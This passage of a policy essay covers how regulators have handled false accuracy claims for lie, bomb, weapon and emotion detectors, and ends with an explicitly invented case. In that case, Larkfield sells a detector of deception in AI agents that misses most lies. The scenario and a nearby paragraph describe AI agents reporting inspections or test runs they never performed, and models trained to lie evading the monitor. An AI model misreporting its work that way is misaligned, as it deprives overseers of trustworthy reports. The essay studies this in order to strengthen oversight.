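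The dispute did reach a court another way, when NITV sued a rival seller, Dektor, for false advertising. Dektor had told police that NITV's product was no more reliable than a coin toss. The judge found that Dektor's owner had deliberately deprived NITV of evidence, and ruled for NITV by default. In December 2019 he awarded it nearly $850,000, as Tushnet (2020) explains in *even in default damages must still be shown*. NITV never had to prove that its machine worked, although the government-funded jail study had made the same comparison with a coin toss 11 years earlier. Dektor had also made false personal attacks on NITV's staff, but an official still shouldn't treat a seller's win by default as evidence that its product works.

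### The British benefits trials

The British government tried Nemesysco's software on welfare claimants, and the first results looked good. Harrow Council in London reported that the software classed 119 claimants, 12% of those it assessed, as high risk, and that investigators found 43 of them receiving incorrect payments. The council put its savings at £336,711, according to TechRadar's *Voice recognition scheme traps benefit scammers*.

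Those numbers can't show whether the software helped. Investigators found a problem with 36% of the people it flagged, but they might have found nearly as many by choosing claimants at random. Harrow needed to investigate a random sample of the claimants the software didn't flag and compare the two rates. A company that advertises how many lies its AI detector caught for a customer leaves out the same comparison.

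The minister responsible told Parliament that the first results "varied from pilot to pilot", IT Pro's *Is voice risk analysis a sound investment?* reports, and the government paid for a larger second phase. Exile on Moan Street (2010), a blog that reproduced a news report, gives the results by type of call:

| Use of the software | Authorities that tried it | Authorities that judged it a success |
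|---|---|---|
| New claims | 9 | 3 |
| Reviews of existing claims | 12 | 1 |
| Reported changes in circumstances | 2 | 1 |

The two phases cost £2.16 million. The Department for Work and Pensions said the evidence was "not compelling enough" to go further, as quoted in rightsnet's *Lie detectors abandoned*. The next year, in reply to a request for information, the department said it could not conclude that the software worked "effectively and consistently" (Department for Work and Pensions, *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011*, 2011).

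The department handled this purchasing decision fairly well. It tested the product before deciding whether to buy it for the whole country, accepted the disappointing results and published its evaluation. But its decision to reject the product applied only to the department. Southwark Council in London later used the same kind of software on people claiming council tax discounts and credited it with helping to catch nearly 4,000 fraudsters, according to a news report quoted in Ministry of Truth's *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities*. A public body that rejects a detector after a trial should send its results to the advertising regulator, which can act on the claims the seller makes to everyone else.

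### Sham bomb and drug detectors

Authorities acted more forcefully against devices that could not work. In the 1990s the Quadro Corporation of South Carolina sold American schools and police departments the Quadro Tracker, a plastic box with a swinging antenna that supposedly pointed towards drugs, guns or explosives. Some versions cost thousands of dollars. The FBI investigated and found no working parts, and in April 1996 a federal judge in Texas permanently barred the company from selling it.

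The injunction did not apply to other people selling similar devices. A British businessman, James McCormick, sold one called the ADE 651, which he had developed from a novelty golf ball finder that cost about $20. Iraq bought large numbers for its checkpoints, some at tens of thousands of dollars each. In January 2010 the BBC had a Cambridge laboratory examine one of the cards that supposedly tuned the device to explosives, and the card contained only a shop's anti-theft tag. The British government banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan that month, and police arrested McCormick. In 2013 a London jury convicted him of fraud, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

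Iraqi police were still using the devices in July 2016, more than six years after the export ban. The prime minister ordered their removal only after a bombing in Baghdad that month killed about 300 people. A regulator that acts against a lie detector therefore also needs to find out who is relying on it and tell them to stop.

These cases were easier to prove than a case about an AI detector will be. A tester can hide explosives in one of several boxes and see whether the device finds them, and an expert can open the device and see that it is empty. AI detectors contain real software, and many of them detect something. Fraud prosecutors also have to prove dishonesty. McCormick's use of golf ball finders helped them do that, but the founders of a detector company may sincerely believe in a bad test. Prosecutors will therefore convict few of these sellers of fraud. Section 5 of the FTC Act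 is better suited to these cases because it doesn't require proof that the seller meant to deceive.

### Warnings about emotion recognition

Regulators can also warn a whole industry before bringing a case. In October 2022 the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told organisations to assess the risks before using software that is supposed to read emotions. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". The office said it would investigate organisations that used them irresponsibly.

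In a May 2023 policy statement on biometric information, the FTC warned that unsupported claims about the accuracy of biometric technology could violate section 5 of the FTC Act. It also said that a company could deceive buyers with tests that did not reflect real conditions, or with results that held for only some groups of people.

The FTC followed its warning with two cases about facial recognition. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using the technology for surveillance, after alleging that false matches had led staff to accuse innocent customers of theft. A year later it announced a settlement with a seller, IntelliVision, which had advertised its software as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim and had trained the software on the faces of about 100,000 people, rather than the millions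 it had claimed. Neither the FTC nor the British office appears to have brought a case over a claim to read emotions, and the complaint against the interview company HireVue had not led to one either.

Regulators can issue warnings quickly, and sellers who have been warned can't easily claim they didn't know the rules. Warnings may also have persuaded some companies to drop a claim or a product without any public record. But if several years pass without a case, sellers can reasonably conclude that the risk of enforcement is small. An authority that warns companies selling deception detectors should plan to ask some of them for their evidence within months.

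### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sold AI-based scanners to schools as a faster alternative to metal detectors, and said they would detect weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops. In October 2022 a student at a school in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife past one of the scanners and stabbed another student. The FTC alleged that the school then raised the scanner's sensitivity and got a false alarm rate of 50%. Evolv had suggested in its advertising that schools could avoid both missed weapons and false alarms, but the school had to choose between them. Buyers of detectors of deception in AI systems face a similar choice.

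The settlement came in November 2024, two years after the stabbing. It prohibits Evolv from making unsupported claims about what its scanners detect, and let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv paid no penalty and said the case concerned its past marketing, not whether its system worked.

Letting customers cancel their contracts suits detectors because customers often sign for several years and learn about the errors later. It also shows whether customers still want the product once they know the facts. A school that found the scanner useful could keep it, and the FTC didn't have to decide whether the product was worth having.

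### Cox Media Group's "Active Listening"

In 2023 Cox Media Group, an American broadcasting and marketing company, began selling small businesses a service called Active Listening. Cox said that AI detected relevant conversations through people's phones, televisions and smart speakers, so that local businesses could advertise to them. The news site 404 Media reported on the sales pitch that December. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

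The FTC announced settlements in May 2026 and finalized the orders in August. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The money will go towards refunds for Cox's customers. None of the firms admitted wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that they had largely wound down the service by mid-2024, so the final orders came about two years too late to stop it.

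The FTC charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive its customers, through marketing materials and sales pitches. This charge would be useful against sellers of lie detectors, because many detectors will reach customers through resellers, and a developer that supplies a false accuracy figure could be liable in the same way.

The orders last 20 years and require each firm to keep any test or other evidence that contradicts a claim for five years after it last makes that claim. A detector company under such an order couldn't delete a bad test result. PPC Land explains that the debts would also survive bankruptcy, which matters when the seller is a start-up that may soon close.

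### Where the FTC stands now

The FTC's main new proposal on AI, made on 1 July 2026, is a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) summarises the FTC's argument that people expect the most accurate and faithful answer an AI system can give, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers answers towards some other objective. This would apply even if the company did so to comply with a state law. The proposal's central idea is reasonable, since users can't allow for a bias that nobody has disclosed.

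The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, agrees with the FTC that conflicting state laws are a problem. But in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), it objects that the agency would have to decide which AI answers were distorted by ideology, and calls this "algorithmic speech policing". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government is not allowed to make itself the arbiter of truth.

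These objections are much weaker against an ordinary case about a detector's accuracy. To judge a claim of 99% accuracy, the FTC compares that number with the company's tests and takes no side on any political question. The exception would be a detector that scored models as dishonest for their answers on disputed subjects, because the agency would have to decide what the honest answer was. For its first cases, the agency should choose ones that a record can settle, such as those where an agent reported passing tests it never ran.

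The FTC has also begun to examine how AI developers describe their own products. On 14 October 2026, after a series of safety incidents, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents. International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the demands cover security failures, privacy, safeguards, marketing materials and internal documents on how the companies describe capabilities and risks. The demands do not mean that either company broke the law. But if the FTC treats statements about a model's safety as advertising claims, a developer that tells customers a detector found its model honest would also need evidence for that statement.

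The FTC's capacity is limited. Only two of its five seats were filled when it voted on the Cox orders. In March 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order the FTC had issued against the software company Intuit through its internal court, and questioned whether the agency may decide deceptive advertising cases that way. Settlements seem safe for now, according to PPC Land, but a detector company that refuses to settle may be in a stronger position than before.

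### Remedies and their limits

An authority can combine several remedies, and each leaves a gap.

| Remedy | Example | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the claim | Workado, the seller of a tool for spotting AI-written text | Customers may go on believing what they read earlier |
| Notice to customers | Workado | People harmed by the customers' decisions hear nothing |
| Refunds | Cox Media Group | The seller may have spent the money |
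| Cancellation | Evolv | Customers whose contracts have ended get nothing |
| Penalties | Rogers in Canada, over its claims about dropped calls | A small company may be unable to pay |
| Ban on sales | Quadro Tracker | Other sellers can copy the product, and a ban would be excessive for a tool with some value |

American law makes it hard to recover money in a first case against a company. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its usual route to federal court to obtain refunds. Without a settlement, the agency generally has to win an order against a deceptive advertiser first, then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The company normally faces fines only if it breaks the order.

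The FTC can sometimes avoid this delay. A court can impose penalties for a company's first offence if the FTC has formally notified the company that it already found a practice unlawful and the company then knowingly engages in that practice. In April 2023 the agency sent notices about unsupported product claims to about 670 companies, mainly sellers of remedies and food supplements. It could send the same notice to every company that advertises a deception detector. But the notices rely on orders from the FTC's internal court, so the Intuit ruling may give companies a new argument against them.

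Even a full refund does little to deter false claims if few sellers are caught. Suppose a false claim earns a company $2 million, and the chance that an authority acts is one in four. If the company only has to give the money back, it loses $500,000 on average and keeps $1.5 million. The authority would have to take more than $8 million to make the claim unprofitable on average, which would bankrupt most start-ups. If the chance of action rose to four in five, that threshold would fall to $2.5 million. Customers rarely notice a detector's failures, so the cheapest way for the authority to raise that chance is to ask every seller that advertises an accuracy figure for its evidence, without waiting for complaints.

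How quickly a regulator can act depends partly on the kind of case. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, lists two FTC cases that began in 2024 and settled only in August 2026. In a third, against a credit repair company, the FTC filed its complaint on 3 August and obtained a temporary restraining order and a freeze on the company's assets the next day. Courts act that fast when they see strong evidence of continuing harm. An authority could seek similar emergency relief if a developer was about to release a model in reliance on a worthless test.

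### Who else can act

State attorneys general can use their own laws on deceptive trade practices, as Texas did against the health care company Pieces Technologies. They may move sooner than a federal agency with three empty seats, and some can ask for penalties in a first case.

Competitors can sue over false advertising that takes away their customers. They understand the technology and can often afford experts, which makes them good at finding errors. But they have no reason to expose a weakness their own products share, and the public learns nothing from a confidential settlement.

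Buyers can sue for breach of contract, and their case is much stronger if the contract states the promised sensitivity and false positive rate. Investors can sue a company that misled them about its product, as Evolv's shareholders did in 2024, the year of the FTC settlement. People harmed by a customer's reliance on a detector have the hardest case to make because they bought nothing and saw no advertisement. The families in the Escondido case still won an order for a trial against NITV, which then settled.

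In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) can rule against an advertisement without going to court. In April 2026 it upheld a complaint about a skin serum advertised as "clinically proven" to work in two weeks (CTPA, *ASA Ruling on Misleading Clinically Proven Claim*, 2026). The study behind the claim had lasted ten weeks. The authority can't impose fines, but it can alert media owners to a misleading advertisement and refer an advertiser who won't comply to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law (ASA, *Codes and rulings*).

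### The Larkfield file

Larkfield is an invented company. It sells Assay, a detector that reads the internal states of AI agents, to 140 business customers at $60,000 a year. On its website, Larkfield promises to "verify honesty with 99% accuracy".

In week 1, a freight company complains to the regulator. It has compared its AI agent's reports with its warehouse records and found 40 reports of inspections that the agent knew it had not done. Assay had flagged 9 of them. The regulator saves dated copies of Larkfield's website, brochures and sales presentations, including those that its resellers use. It also asks the freight company for the records, because 40 reports from one agent can't establish an error rate for the product.

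In week 3, the regulator asks Larkfield what "99% accuracy" means and orders it to hand over every test of Assay, including abandoned ones, with the data, thresholds and product versions. It also asks for customer complaints, internal messages about the claim and a list of customers. Larkfield must preserve all of this. A careful company would already have collected most of it, since Fisher Phillips advises AI companies to keep an "evidence file" for each performance claim.

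**Week 8: the evidence.** Larkfield bases the figure on one test of 10,000 answers, 100 of them lies that a model told on instruction.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 40 | 60 |
| Honest answers | 40 | 9,860 |

Assay classified 9,900 of the 10,000 answers correctly, or 99%, but a tool that never flagged anything would have been just as accurate. Assay missed 60% of the lies. The file also contains a later test on models trained to lie, in which Assay caught only 6 of 60, and a message from an engineer asking the marketing team to remove the 99% figure.

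In week 12, Larkfield's lawyers reply that the arithmetic is correct and that the buyers are professionals. They add that 99.4% of the answers Assay passed were honest (9,860 of 9,920), so a customer who relied on a pass would nearly always have been right. All of this is true, but a compliance officer who reads "verify honesty" expects the product to be the reason for that high rate, and 99% of the answers were honest without it. The regulator concludes that the claim misleads its intended readers and that Larkfield had no reasonable basis for the claim as they would understand it. The engineer's message isn't needed to prove this, but it helps justify refunds because it shows that Larkfield knew of the problem.

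The regulator could stop there, but in week 20 it pays for an outside test because customers need to know what Assay can do and Larkfield may contest the case. A laboratory with no ties to Larkfield tests the version that customers receive. Assay catches 58 of 200 lies (29%) and flags 30 of 3,000 honest answers (1%).

**Week 30: the order.** Larkfield settles without admitting wrongdoing. The order has six main terms:

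1. Larkfield stops claiming that Assay verifies honesty, and makes no claim about its accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. Any accuracy figure must come with the sensitivity and false positive rate.
2. It sends the correction to its resellers within five days and stops supplying any that keep using the old claim.
3. It sends every customer a notice that the regulator has written: "In independent tests, Assay missed 71% of lies. If you used it to decide that a model was safe, review that decision now."
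4. Customers may cancel without charge. Larkfield refunds the unused part of their fees and pays into a fund for customers who bought Assay because of the claim.
5. It keeps all tests of Assay, favourable or not, and gives the regulator the results for each new version before advertising them.
6. It reports on its compliance every year, and further violations carry penalties.

The regulator does not ban Assay. If one report in 100 is a lie, about 23% of the reports Assay flags will be lies, compared with 1% of reports chosen at random, so a company with staff to check the flagged reports may still want it. Larkfield can advertise it as a tool that flags some false reports for review.

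The customer list shows that three AI developers had cited Assay when they decided to release a model. They are not parties to the order, and the notice can only advise them to review their decisions. The regulator therefore sends the laboratory's results to each developer's safety auditor on the day it publishes the order, and asks whether the release is still justified without Assay.
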